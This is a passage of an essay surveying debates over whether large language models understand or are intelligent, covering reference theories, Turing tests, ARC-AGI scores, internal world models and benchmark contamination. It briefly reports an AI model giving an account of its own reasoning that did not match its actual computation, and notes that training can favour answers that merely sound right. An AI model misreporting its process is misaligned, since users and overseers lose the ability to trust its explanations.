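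Premise 3 is most plausible for a perfect predictor, which nobody has built. For real models, prediction gives a reason to expect some understanding but doesn't show how much. In Stanford eCorner's *Inside OpenAI* (2023), Sutskever called prediction "the way you operationalize understanding". It provides something to measure in place of a notion that is hard to define. The measurement is useful, but a sceptic will say that it measures something other than understanding.

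In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel while still at OpenAI, Sutskever rejected the objection that a system trained to predict what people write could at best match them. He argued that a good enough predictor might be able to work out from the behaviour of ordinary people how someone with far greater insight would behave, even if no such person exists. Training on checked answers later gave models a more direct way to go beyond their sources.

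### The training objective

Some sceptics commit what Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy when they respond that, whatever a model learned, all it does is predict tokens. The same reasoning applied to evolution would wrongly imply that all people do is reproduce, and that they cannot do algebra. Natural selection favours whatever helps organisms to leave descendants, but it produced brains that can do algebra and that allow some people to decide against having children.

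The description "it predicts the next token" is also too general to exclude anything. A model that continues "17 × 24 =" with "408" may have remembered the answer or multiplied the numbers. Both count as predicting tokens, just as copying an answer and working it out both count as moving a pen. Keller and Eisenmann similarly think that people who infer from the simplicity of the training objective that models merely memorise patterns have misconceptions about what optimisation can produce.

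The comparison with evolution is limited. An animal that misjudged the edge of a cliff died, but pretraining penalises a network only for giving too little probability to the right word, so it might leave out things that evolution could not. Surprising abilities may also have ordinary explanations. Millière and Buckner point out that a model's plausible chess moves are not very mysterious if its training text contains thousands of chess games.

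Exposing the fallacy does not prove that any model reasons. It only stops sceptics from settling the matter by describing the training.

### Meaning without a body

Bender and Koller's octopus could not understand "coconut" because it had no contact with coconuts. Several theories of meaning allow words to have meaning without such contact, and philosophers developed the main ones long before large language models existed.

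In the 1970s Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued that a word can refer to something through the history of its use, whatever the speaker knows. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) applies this argument to language models. Suppose that ants at a picnic leave tracks in the sand that happen to look like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and that your friend Luke, who is taking a logic class, texts you the same sentence. The ants have said nothing, but Luke has said something false about Giuseppe Peano, because Kurt Gödel proved that result.

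Luke knows of Peano only from one short, mistaken article. His only substantive belief about Peano is actually true of Gödel, and he could not tell the two men apart. When he says "Peano," he still refers to Peano, because he picked up the name from people whose use of it goes back to Peano. Putnam made a similar point about trees. Many people cannot tell an elm from a beech, but one of them who points to an elm and calls it a beech has made a mistake, which is possible only if "beech" means beech when they say it.

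Putnam also imagined a planet, Twin Earth, where the liquid in the rivers looks and behaves like water but is chemically different. Before anyone knew any chemistry, people there would have had the same beliefs about their liquid as people on Earth had about water. Yet their word "water" would have referred to the liquid on their planet, because they had always used it for that liquid.

For language models, the argument is:

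1. A word refers through the history of its use in a community, which individual speakers need not know.
2. The words in a model's training text have such histories.
3. A model that learns to use these words counts as part of the community, in the sense that matters for reference.
4. Therefore the words a model produces can refer to things in the world.

Mandelkern and Linzen think the central question is whether premise 3 is true, and they do not claim to have settled it. They think appearances favour the premise, since models such as ChatGPT use language in ordinary ways and are much more like Luke than like the ants.

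The main objection rests on Kripke's view that someone who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the people they got it from. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) uses this requirement to argue against Mandelkern and Linzen. If a model cannot intend anything, the chain of use that leads back to Peano does not extend to the model.

Mandelkern and Linzen have a good answer to a more demanding version of the objection, that speakers must intend to refer to whatever fits their beliefs. If that were so, Luke's "Peano" would refer to Gödel, and it plainly does not. But Kripke requires only that speakers intend to go along with other people's usage. Millière and Buckner describe several replies to this weaker requirement. Koch argues that a model's design can take the place of this intention, because developers build models to carry on existing patterns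 of use. Pepp would drop the requirement, since people can pass on a name by repeating it involuntarily. Borg thinks that a model's sentences have meaning through deference to the linguistic community, even though the model lacks the kind of intentionality that agency and conscious understanding would require.

These replies are plausible, but each lowers the standard for reference, so that referring to something has less to do with understanding it. If mechanical repetition is enough, a recorded station announcement refers to the next train. And Luke refers to Peano while knowing almost nothing about him. The causal theory is therefore a strong reply to the claim that a model's output is meaningless, but it gives little support to the claim that the model understands that output.

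A more promising theory for this case is conceptual-role theory, which holds that a concept's meaning lies largely in its relations to other concepts. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, use the example of a postage stamp. Stamps could be made of clear glass or be too small to see, and intelligent ants might use scents as stamps. Nobody who knows the word has considered all these possibilities, so its meaning cannot come from a list of the things it refers to. Its meaning comes, roughly, from the fact that people pay for a stamp and attach it to a letter so that someone will deliver the letter. When people began to pay by credit card, everyone knew at once that they could buy stamps that way too. Other words, such as "justice" or "perpetual motion machine", are meaningful even though they have no object to refer to.

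The argument that models understand also requires that a learner can recover these relations from text. Piantadosi and Hill think this is possible because human concepts shaped the text. They compare it to working out a theory of gravity from the movements of the moon, which is possible because gravity produced those movements. Colour is a good test because it seems that a person must see it to understand it. Sutskever told Huang that networks trained only on text know that red is more like orange than like blue. Piantadosi and Hill cite experiments in which a text-only model recovered important parts of how colours relate to one another.

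Sutskever thinks a large amount of text can partly substitute for visual experience. A person hears about a billion words in a lifetime and would learn little about colour from them alone, but a model that reads trillions of words can learn a good deal, because text gradually accumulates information about what people see.

On this theory the octopus understands part of what "coconut" means but lacks the part that would help it find one, just as people who did not know that water is H₂O could not have identified it by its chemistry. In response to the objection about intentions, Piantadosi and Hill argue that a model's sentences express its internal states, and that the model probably does some implicit planning as it writes, though less than a person does. They acknowledge that the models they discuss could not simulate how their words or actions would affect their surroundings, and lacked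 knowledge of the goals and desires behind what people say.

Conceptual-role theory has its own problems, some of which Millière and Buckner set out. If every concept depends on its relations to all the others, a small change anywhere might alter the meaning of everything, and no two people would share a concept. Ned Block's version of the theory requires the network of concepts to connect with perception and behaviour, and a text-only model has neither in any straightforward sense. It is also unclear whether a statistical link between "stamp" and "deliver" amounts to inference in the theory's sense, in which one thought gives a reason for another.

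Even so, the theory suggests that models should do best with concepts defined mostly by rules. Much business software deals with such concepts, including invoices, contracts and bookings. Something is an invoice mostly because of its place in a set of rules about who owes what to whom, so a model that had only read about invoices could have most of the concept. It would be at a greater disadvantage with software that steers a wheelchair.

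A third account of meaning uses function to explain how a representation can be wrong. Suppose a state in a frog's brain occurs when a fly passes, and sometimes when a bee does. If the state represents whatever causes it, it represents "fly or bee" and can never be wrong. Philosophers usually avoid this result by appealing to the state's function. The state exists because it helped the frog's ancestors catch flies, so the frog makes a mistake when a bee triggers it.

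Pretraining selects internal states that help a language model match text, whether or not the text is true. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that post-training changes this. As Millière and Buckner explain the argument, people who rate a model's answers prefer accurate ones, so training keeps the internal states that help to get facts right. Those states then have the function of representing the world, and they can misrepresent it. But people can reward only what looks accurate to them, so the same training also favours states that make an answer sound right. Training rewards inaccurate answers less often when the rater is an expert or a program can check the answer.

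### Judging machines as people judge one another

Nobody examines a colleague's brain before deciding that she understands the accounts. People listen to what she says about them and see what she does when something doesn't add up. The argument from parity asks for the same treatment for machines:

1. People credit one another with understanding on the strength of what they say and do.
2. The best language models now say and do many of the same things.
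3. If evidence is good enough for people, it is good enough for machines, unless some relevant difference makes it less reliable.
4. No such difference is known.
5. Therefore language models deserve credit for understanding too.

In 1950, Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a test of whether a computer could pass for a person in written conversation. He compared this to an oral examination, which teachers use to find out whether a student understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion". Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, quotes the comparison and adds the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between friendly conversation and aggressive probing. A model that satisfies ordinary users in a friendly chat may still fail when an expert probes for its weaknesses, and only success under that kind of probing is much like passing an oral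 examination.

Functionalism, a theory in the philosophy of mind, supports the argument. Functionalists hold that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role, regardless of what it is made of. The belief that it is raining, for example, is a state that typically results from seeing or hearing rain and leads people who want to stay dry to take an umbrella. On this view, a state in a computer that played the whole of that role would be the same belief. Searle's Chinese room is an attempt to refute this. A state's role includes its connections with other inner states as well as with outward behaviour, so to judge whether a model understands, a functionalist must consider how it produces its answers as well as the answers themselves.

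Dennett himself put less weight on a system's internal workings. His intentional stance means predicting what something will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. The practical way to predict a chess computer's next move, for example, is to assume that it knows the rules and wants to win, then look for a good move. Dennett held that if we can predict something's behaviour reliably and extensively in this way, it really does have beliefs. A programmer watching a coding agent may well think, "It believes the fault is in the date function, so it will open that file next." Such predictions are often right, and nobody could make them by calculating with the model's billions of weights.

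Cappelen and Dever go further, according to Millière and Buckner. They argue that when people say a model answers questions, this is literally true. On their view, only something with beliefs and intentions can answer a question, so anyone who accepts that models answer questions must also accept that they have beliefs and intentions.

A sceptic can use Dennett's own standard to challenge this. A person who believes the fault is in the date function will still believe it if someone rephrases the question, but a model's answer may change. Millière and Buckner mention this instability as a reason to doubt that models have stable beliefs. The intentional stance works best where a model behaves consistently, so uneven ability counts against applying it to models.

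In early 2026 Nature published a comment by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, who argue that human-level intelligence is already here. According to Erika Johnson's account for the University of California, they looked for increasingly demanding evidence instead of a single decisive test, because people judge one another that way. The first level is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second is gold-medal results in academic olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. They conclude that the leading models meet both. The third is revolutionary scientific discoveries, which few people ever make, so the four do not think general intelligence requires them. The mathematical results of autumn 2026, which came after the comment, bring the third level closer.

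*Turing cycles* (2026) objects that the *Nature* comment shifts from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence". The difference matters for forecasts. Many teenagers have general intelligence but can't do most jobs, and a system with the same limits would hardly count as AGI. The comment's evidence is stronger for the claim that language models have general intelligence than for the claim that they are AGI.

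An earlier essay, Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, defends the bolder claim that today's AI is already general by comparing language models with ENIAC, the general-purpose electronic computer of 1945. ENIAC was far slower, less reliable and harder to use than today's computers, but it was already general. The essay argues that future AI will improve on today's models as later computers improved on ENIAC. The comparison is helpful, but ENIAC's faults were largely in parts that engineers could find and replace, while a model that misreads a request may have no faulty part.

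Judging models and people by the same standard can also work in a model's favour when the model makes mistakes. Millière and Buckner describe research on the Wason selection task, in which people decide what they must check to find out whether a rule has been broken. People do better when the rule concerns something familiar, such as underage drinking, than when it concerns letters and numbers, although the logic is the same. Lampinen and colleagues found in 2024 that language models show a similar pattern. Few people conclude from these errors that humans cannot reason, so similar errors do not show that models cannot. This defence does not cover the errors that models make and people would not.

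Block devised the best-known objection to judging by behaviour alone. In a 1981 paper he imagined a machine, now called Blockhead, with an enormous table of every sensible conversation of a certain length, all written in advance. After each message from the user, the machine finds the conversation so far in the table and returns the next line. It could talk as well as any person just by looking up replies, but few people would say that it understands. If it doesn't, premise 1 leaves out an assumption people make when they judge a colleague by what she says, which is that she is not reading from such a table.

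A language model is not Blockhead, the imagined machine that looks up every reply in a table, because the table would be too large to exist. If only ten tokens were sensible at each point in a conversation, a conversation of 100 tokens (about 75 words) could go in 10¹⁰⁰ ways, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. GPT-3 had fewer than 10¹² weights. A network of that size can memorise some passages word for word, but it has to produce most of its replies by some method that covers many cases at once. Evidence that models write sentences absent from their training text supports the same conclusion.

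A language model is far smaller than Blockhead's table, which answers the charge that it is a lookup table. But its method still may not amount to understanding, since a large collection of rules of thumb would also be far smaller than the table. Supporters who accept Block's point that the method matters therefore need evidence about what happens inside the models.

Rapaport thinks language models may well not be intelligent, but that whether people treat them as intelligent matters more than what intelligence "really is." Someone who accepts the AI summary at the top of a Google search is treating it like a knowledgeable person's reply, perhaps without noticing. Rapaport also says the models' answers are not trustworthy, so the practical danger is the same whether or not the models are intelligent.

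### Understanding without reliability

People can credit the models with understanding without claiming that they are reliable, and Sutskever has never claimed that they are. In the conversation where he described the detective novel, he called reliability the biggest obstacle to making the models truly useful. He said they had many abilities but did not exercise them dependably. He told Patel that the models might be in the same position as self-driving cars, which seemed to do everything but still had a long way to go. He thought AI was unlikely to have little economic value by 2030, but said that if it did, the reason would be that people still had to check every answer.

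By November 2025 Sutskever was more troubled by how unevenly the models performed. In Patel's *Ilya Sutskever*, Sutskever describes asking a model to fix a bug in a program. The model fixes it but introduces a second bug. When told about the second, it brings back the first, and this can go on indefinitely. He found it hard to reconcile this with the models' excellent test results. One of his explanations is that companies choose training tasks with public tests in mind, and that what the models learn from these tasks does not carry over well to other work.

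Sutskever compared the models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best. Another student practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Sutskever and Patel agreed that the second would have the better career, and Sutskever said the models are like the first, only more so. Yet the first student does understand competitive programming. Sutskever also compared the models with teenagers, who have seen only a tiny fraction of the models' training data and know much less, but know what they know more deeply and would not make the models' mistakes.

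## What would count as understanding or intelligence

Whether Sutskever's over-practised student understands programming depends on the standard. The student plainly does if solving the problems is enough, but the other student may understand more if the standard is how quickly someone learns an unfamiliar kind of work. People who argue about language models use at least six standards, often without naming them, and a model can meet one while failing another.

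### Conversation that passes for human

In Alan Turing's 1950 imitation game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a hidden man and woman, and the man tries to pass for the woman. Turing proposed having a computer take the man's place. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024) presents his reasoning as a challenge to explain why people would count as intelligent but a machine that could imitate them on every topic "from logic to love" would not.

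On this view, anything that converses like a person is intelligent, whatever goes on inside it. A crow cannot take the test because it cannot converse. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that the often-quoted pass mark of 70% after five minutes comes from a separate prediction Turing made about machines around the year 2000, not from the criterion itself.

Language models have passed several versions of the Turing test. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had people chat for five minutes with a person and a machine at once, then say which was the person. They chose GPT-4.5 in 73% of games when it was instructed to play a particular human character, and in 36% without those instructions. The team also ran a version with fifteen-minute conversations, according to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*. Researchers in Finland expected the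 local language and culture to help judges identify the model, but *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that judges were right in 17 of 36 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in three.

Interrogators have done better under other conditions. In *A Rigorous Turing Test*, Temtsin (2025) set no time limit, and only one participant mistook GPT-4 for a person, though GPT-4 was also an older model. *Human or Machine?* (2026) reports that human judges classified about 73% of spoken dialogues correctly.

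The meaning of a pass is less clear. Jones and Bergen also tested ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple rules and hardly anyone would say understands anything. People took it for the human 23% of the time, slightly more often than GPT-4o (21%), which could do far more. Bergen told the university that the test is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness", and that the successful models won by making mistakes like a person's. Jones calls the test a game about lying. A machine that always admitted to being a machine would lose, even if it understood everything the interrogator said.

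Rapaport thinks the verdict on whether a program is intelligent depends heavily on the judge. He describes a user who pretended to be Hamlet in a chat with ELIZA. The program happened to repeat an earlier remark at a moment when the remark gave the user a new idea about the play, but the insight was entirely the user's.

### Answers that survive changes

Another standard is whether a system keeps answering correctly when someone rewords the question or asks about a new case. Memorising answers is not enough to meet this standard, but a system can meet it even if it works quite differently from a human mind.

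An ordinary test score can't establish understanding or intelligence, largely because of data contamination. Many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) appear with their answers in the web text that developers train models on. Outsiders can seldom check which benchmarks were in a model's training data, because most companies don't publish that data. In *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests*, Ananya reports that OpenAI acknowledged finding parts of two benchmarks in GPT-4's training data.

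Testers can keep their questions private, write new ones after a model's training has ended, or alter familiar ones. In an experiment Ananya describes, researchers asked six models whether one sentence implied another. For example, if there were beads of perspiration on a man's brow, then sweat built up on his face. The researchers kept the pairs that a model had judged correctly and reworded the second sentence without changing its meaning. On sentences from outside the training data, models changed as many as 58% of their answers. Another team asked GPT-4 to add 27 and 62 in base 9, where the answer is 100 instead of 89. It beat chance on such problems but did far worse than in ordinary arithmetic. The methods still work, though these results are too old to be a guide to current models.

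Melanie Mitchell recommends borrowing methods from psychologists who study babies and animals, Quanta Magazine reports. Those psychologists cannot assume that their subjects think as adults do. As a warning, she cites Clever Hans, a horse from the early 1900s that seemed to do sums, tapping out the answers with a hoof. When the psychologist Oskar Pfungst had people ask questions whose answers they did not know, Hans failed. The horse had been watching for slight movements that people made when he reached the right number.

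Studies of babies need similar care. A baby who has seen many pictures of two dots may stare longer at three because the number has changed, or only because there is more black on the page. Researchers therefore shrink the dots to keep the amount of black the same. They also try not to underestimate babies. A baby may know where a toy is but lack the coordination to reach for it, so researchers record where the baby looks. A test may likewise underestimate a model that has to answer without first working through the problem.

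It is hard to say how much change to a task a competent system should be able to handle. Most people also add more slowly and less accurately in base 9 than in base 10, but we don't conclude that they don't understand addition.

### Efficiency in learning new skills

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argued that skill at a task is the wrong thing to measure, because developers can buy skill with enough training data. He defined a system's intelligence as "a measure of its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". For a system that reaches a given level of skill at one task, his formula comes down roughly to this:

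intelligence ∝ generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

One way to measure intelligence is by how efficiently a system learns new tasks, taking into account its priors (what was built in), its experience (what it has learned from) and the generalisation difficulty (how far the task goes beyond both). If two systems with the same priors play a new card game equally well, one after ten games and the other after ten million, the first is more intelligent by this measure. A program that plays superb chess after millions of games but can learn nothing else does badly.

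Chollet built the ARC puzzles to test this ability. In the first two versions, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to find the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of games without instructions. A system has to explore each game, work out how it behaves, decide what the goal is and plan how to reach it, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. People can solve all of the games. The early scores below come from the 2025 paper by Chollet and colleagues on ARC-AGI-2 and the ARC Prize Foundation's 2026 paper on ARC-AGI-3, and the latest come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

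| Reported | System | Test | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | OpenAI's o3 | ARC-AGI-2 | 3% | none |
| March 2026 | Leading models | ARC-AGI-3 | under 1% | none |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | ARC-AGI-3 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | ARC-AGI-3 | 70.3% | 100% |
| December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | ARC-AGI-3 | 81.2% | none |

In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The adapted setup adds software that also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) seems to overstate the case by crediting this software for Astra's score. According to ARC Prize, the software supplies memory but no information about the games, and a person who kept forgetting the reasons for earlier moves would play badly too.

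But the software around a model matters a good deal. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent built on a freely available model. The agent tests guesses about a game with short bursts of moves and keeps files of confirmed rules and rejected guesses. It scored 75.56% on the ARC-AGI-3 contest's public leaderboard using a single graphics card, and Frieder attributes the score to many design choices rather than any one component.

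GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels, which matters more than its scores under Chollet's definition. ARC Prize, the foundation Chollet co-founded, highlights the model's compact descriptions of the games but does not conclude that the gap between AI and people has closed. It defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a person can, just as efficiently, and is already preparing ARC-AGI-4, according to Faisal. Researchers at the Santa Fe Institute have found models solving earlier ARC-style puzzles by unintended shortcuts, which supports Marcus's caution about how robust the new ability is. Scores also don't measure how much practice on similar games a model had in training, which is part of Chollet's formula.

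Chollet's definition fits intelligence better than understanding. A bookkeeper who has done the same firm's accounts for forty years may be slow to learn a new game but still understand the accounts better than anyone else.

### An internal model that works

Some researchers judge understanding by how a system arrives at its answers. On their view, a system understands a domain if it contains a model of how that domain works and uses the model to produce its behaviour. Blockhead, an imaginary machine that looks up every reply in a table, fails this test however well it talks.

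Harvard University's *Does AI understand?* describes how Keyon Vafa, who studies AI there, applies this test. Vafa and his colleagues trained a network on directions for driving around Manhattan, and its own directions were accurate 99% of the time. But the map they pieced together from its answers included nonexistent roads and jumps across Central Park. Vafa concluded that the network had no real conception of Manhattan.

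Later work complicates his conclusion. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) reports that Queloz, Beckmann and a colleague looked inside the network and recovered an accurate map of Manhattan. On detours and unusually long trips, however, the network kept poor track of where the taxi was on that map. If understanding required only an accurate internal map, the network would count as understanding Manhattan, which is implausible when it loses track of the taxi. The criterion therefore has to include using the internal map properly. Applying the criterion also requires probes and interventions, which are methods for finding what a network represents and whether this affects its output.

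### Explaining and asking what if

Philosophers who study understanding usually distinguish it from knowledge. In *Better Understanding, Understanding Better*, Wei (2026) describes a child who knows that faulty wiring caused a fire, having been told so, but cannot explain how. Queloz and Beckmann summarise several accounts of what the child lacks. Alison Hills and Henk de Regt treat understanding as a cluster of abilities that show mastery of the reasons why something is so. James Woodward and Judea Pearl emphasise knowing what would happen if something were different. On this view, a person who understands the fire could say whether a fuse would have prevented it.

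By this standard, a system has to explain, predict and diagnose as well as give right answers. Turing had something similar in mind when he imagined asking a machine why its sonnet said "a summer's day" and not "a spring day", and the machine answering that "a spring day" wouldn't scan.

A language model may give a good explanation that does not describe what it did. Queloz and Beckmann describe how Claude added 36 and 59. One pathway in the network estimated that the sum was near 92, another computed that the last digit was 5, and together they gave 95. When researchers asked how it had done this, Claude described adding the ones, carrying and adding the tens, which is a correct method but not the one it had used.

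Rapaport observes that people may also make up reasons for their own behaviour. Some patients do this to explain odd behaviour after surgeons disconnect their brain hemispheres, and perhaps everyone does it at times. But a person who can explain how to carry digits in addition can normally do it too. GPT-4o correctly explained that the first and third lines must rhyme in an ABAB rhyme scheme, then completed a poem by pairing "out" with "soft". When asked whether those words rhyme, it correctly answered that they do not.

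### A body, motives and care

The last standard is a system's place in the world. Cheryl Chen, a philosopher at Harvard, says that understanding requires being "embedded in the world" in a way that ChatGPT is not. Someone who says "It's raining" has felt rain, and has perhaps been annoyed at forgetting an umbrella. Rapaport lists the initiative to act without a prompt, concern for truth, and a place in society among the things an intelligent system needs. He also quotes the computer scientist Peter Denning, who points out that people take responsibility, keep commitments and love one another.

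A cat meets more of these conditions than a language model that proves theorems, which is a strange result for a test of intelligence. It also seems possible to understand something without caring about it. A tax adviser may find her clients' affairs tedious and know exactly what they owe. She might skip a check because she is bored, but that doesn't mean she fails to understand tax. Rapaport himself doubts that everything on Denning's list is necessary for intelligence.

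Some of what Rapaport thought models lacked in January 2026 has since become easier to test. He wrote that they could not make their own plans and keep track of what their actions had changed. ARC-AGI-3 requires both, but nobody has a comparable test for whether a model cares about the truth.

### One bug fix, six verdicts

Suppose a customer in New York complains that a booking page shows her appointment a day early. The program stores each date as midnight Greenwich time, when it is still the previous evening in New York. A coding agent finds the fault, changes the program to store only the date, runs the tests and explains what was wrong. The owner asks whether customers in Tokyo would have seen the same error. The agent correctly answers that they would not, because midnight in Greenwich is morning in Tokyo on the same date.

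| Criterion | What an assessor would check | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Humanlike conversation | Whether people can tell its messages from a programmer's | Yes, if they cannot |
| Answers that survive changes | Whether it finds the same fault in other programs, and avoids blaming time zones for a different fault | Open, since one success is too few |
| Efficient learning | Whether it can fix an invented calendar system after reading a short manual | Little evidence, since time-zone faults are common in public code |
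| A working internal model | Whether something inside it tracks the date in each place and leads to the fix | Unknown without looking inside |
| Explaining and asking what if | Whether its explanation and predictions are right, and match how it found the fault | Mostly yes, but the match is uncertain |
| A body, motives and care | Whether the missed appointment matters to it | No |

These verdicts are compatible because they concern different questions. The owner of the booking page probably cares most about whether the model could handle other faults, and one correct answer about Tokyo is modest evidence that it could. For a philosopher who thinks understanding requires care, more successful fixes would not be evidence that the model understands.

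### Moving the goalposts

Supporters of the models complain that when a machine does something critics said would require intelligence, the critics name something else. After models passed the Turing test, for example, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum thread *Large language models pass the Turing test* wanted stricter conditions before counting the test as passed. Rapaport recalls that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus listed abilities that older AI programs lacked, and that later programs acquired some of them.

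Critics can reply that a test sometimes turns out to be a bad one after a system passes it. Researchers proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge in 2011 as a test of common sense. In one of its puzzles, described by Ananya, a tree crashes through the roof of a house and the speaker has to get "it" removed or, in another version, "repaired". The system has to say whether "it" is the tree or the roof. A system can answer from word statistics alone, without knowing about trees and roofs, because people write far more often about repairing roofs than about repairing trees. Yanai Elazar and colleagues gave a language model nonsensical versions of such sentences, which nobody should be able to answer, and it was still right at least 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

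The experiment with nonsense sentences was a good reason to distrust the test, and it would have been just as good a reason if every model had failed the test. A critic who rejects a test only because a machine passed it has no such reason and is protecting a conclusion from evidence.

ARC Prize says that its benchmarks must advance as AI does. It can reasonably deny that this changes its standard for intelligence, because Chollet published his definition in 2019 and each new set of puzzles is another attempt to measure intelligence as he defined it. That denial may be harder to defend for ARC-AGI-4, which, according to Faisal, will address an "invention gap" with tasks that require new ideas. If most people could not solve them either, the standard will have risen from what almost everyone can do to what few can.

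People can also lower the standard for machine intelligence. A headline does this when it reports GPT-6.2 Astra's score of 100% but omits its 70.3% on the standard setup. Ananya reports Mitchell's warning that beating people on a benchmark named after a general ability does not mean beating them at that ability. The warning applies to a benchmark with "AGI" in its name.

### Degrees and kinds of understanding

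Many researchers think it is a mistake to treat understanding as a yes-or-no question. In Wei's example, a child explains that the earth orbits the sun because of the sun's gravity. This answer shows understanding by classroom standards, but not by those of an astrophysics seminar, which requires a better explanation.

Wei's logic makes this precise. The formula Uᵢⁿφ means that person i meets the nth in a series of increasingly strict standards for understanding why φ is true. Level 1 is a minimal grasp, level 2 is everyday understanding and some higher level is a scientist's. Ideal understanding means meeting every standard. Another formula, (i ≻ j)φ, means that i understands why φ is true better than j does. Both formulas concern one fact at a time, so a model could understand time zones better than its user does but understand the user's business less well. The logic doesn't specify what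 makes one standard stricter than another, and people who disagree about language models would still disagree about that.

Others think that models differ from people in kind. In a 2023 article, Mitchell and David Krakauer suggested that different problems may suit different forms of understanding. They expected huge statistical models to do best where a task depends on vast amounts of recorded knowledge, and people to do best where knowledge is limited and causes are strong. The first expectation has held up well, but the second looks weaker now that a model has learned the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 in fewer moves than most people. Lin would stop asking whether a system is a parrot or a mind, and instead describe which tasks it can reliably perform.

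### The polyphonic account

Queloz and Beckmann keep the word "understanding" but change what it applies to. People normally assume that someone's understanding of a subject is a single thing that shows in everything they do with it, so someone who can explain a method can probably use it. This assumption works well enough for people, but in a language model, separate mechanisms may produce the explanation of a method and its use.

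They compare a model to a jury with a new panel each day. Each panel reads some of the notes on a shared table, adds more and leaves. Some jurors are experts, and others rely on crude rules, such as counting how often a name comes up. Nobody presides, but the jury has to deliver one verdict on the last day. Each panel stands for a layer of the network, the notes for the information that passes between layers, and the verdict for the next token. They call such a system polyphonic, after music with several independent voices.

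On their account, a model understands what it is doing in a given case if its answer comes from "sound circuitry". This means parts of the network whose states mirror what matters in the domain and which use that match to get answers right. The circuitry has to meet four conditions:

1. It exists somewhere in the network.
2. The case at hand activates it.
3. The network applies it correctly, unlike the Manhattan network, which lost track of the taxi.
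4. It controls the answer, and less reliable mechanisms do not outvote it.

A crude rule can be part of sound circuitry. Claude used two pathways to add 36 + 59, and neither could have found the sum alone, but together they were accurate. Queloz and Beckmann also distinguish how deeply a model understands something from how reliably that understanding controls what the model does. A model that performs unevenly may have a shallow understanding that it applies consistently, or a deep one that often fails to affect its output. More pretraining may help with the first problem, while better post-training may be enough for the second. The paper that reported the ABAB failure called it "Potemkin understanding", after the fake villages that Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great. Queloz and Beckmann answer that the model may have some real understanding, since GPT-4o could explain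 the rhyme scheme and recognise its own mistake.

This account is probably the most useful for explaining jagged ability, but it has two difficulties. First, a pocket calculator seems to meet all four conditions for arithmetic, so either it understands arithmetic or the definition is incomplete. Queloz and Beckmann might accept that calculators understand arithmetic, because they want the concept to help people decide what to trust, and people are right to trust calculators. Second, most of the evidence comes from small models, and nobody can yet trace everything that happens in the largest ones. Queloz and Beckmann suggest falling back on behaviour, such as testing new cases and checking whether irrelevant changes alter the answer, which brings back much of the second criterion.

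### Only the output matters

Queloz and Beckmann call people "indifferentists" if they think the question doesn't matter as long as a model produces what its users want. They say that more people practise this view than defend it in print. Stratos Idreos, a computer scientist at Harvard, comes close to it. He expects specialised models to help find cures for rare diseases without knowing what a disease is, and says that whether or not this counts as understanding, it is certainly useful. Rapaport also thinks people can judge intelligence only by output, but he worries about those who trust that output too easily.

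Queloz and Beckmann argue that it matters whether an AI system understands. They imagine a doctor whose system suggests a surprising diagnosis. The system scored 95% on a benchmark, but she needs to know whether it is right about this patient. She can't settle that by checking how it did on similar cases, because which cases are similar depends on the cause of the illness, which is what she is trying to find out. So she has to ask whether the system has grasped how the disease works or is repeating medical phrases. They argue that anyone who tries to draw this distinction in purely statistical terms ends up reintroducing the idea of understanding under another name. A sceptic could accept the distinction and still refuse to call it understanding, but that disagreement would be mostly about a word.

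The doctor has a problem because she has to act before she can check the answer. When users can check it first, it is much more reasonable for them not to care whether the model understands. The owner of the booking page can set a computer's clock to New York time and see whether the right date appears. That check covers only New York, and the owner would have to think of the other cases to check.

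## What the models' successes and failures show

Researchers can turn a question into a template and generate many test cases from it, whereas the owner of a booking page has to think of them one at a time. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) did this with GSM8K, a popular set of school problems that need only basic arithmetic. The team, mostly from Apple, took 100 of the problems, replaced the names and numbers with variables, and generated 50 versions of each. A model should do equally well on the new versions if it has learned the method, but worse if it has memorised published answers.

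Of the 25 models the team tested, 21 did better on the original questions than on a typical new set. This suggests that some of the original questions had been in their training data. The best models showed little or no difference. GPT-4o, for example, scored 95% on the originals and averaged 94.9% on the new versions.

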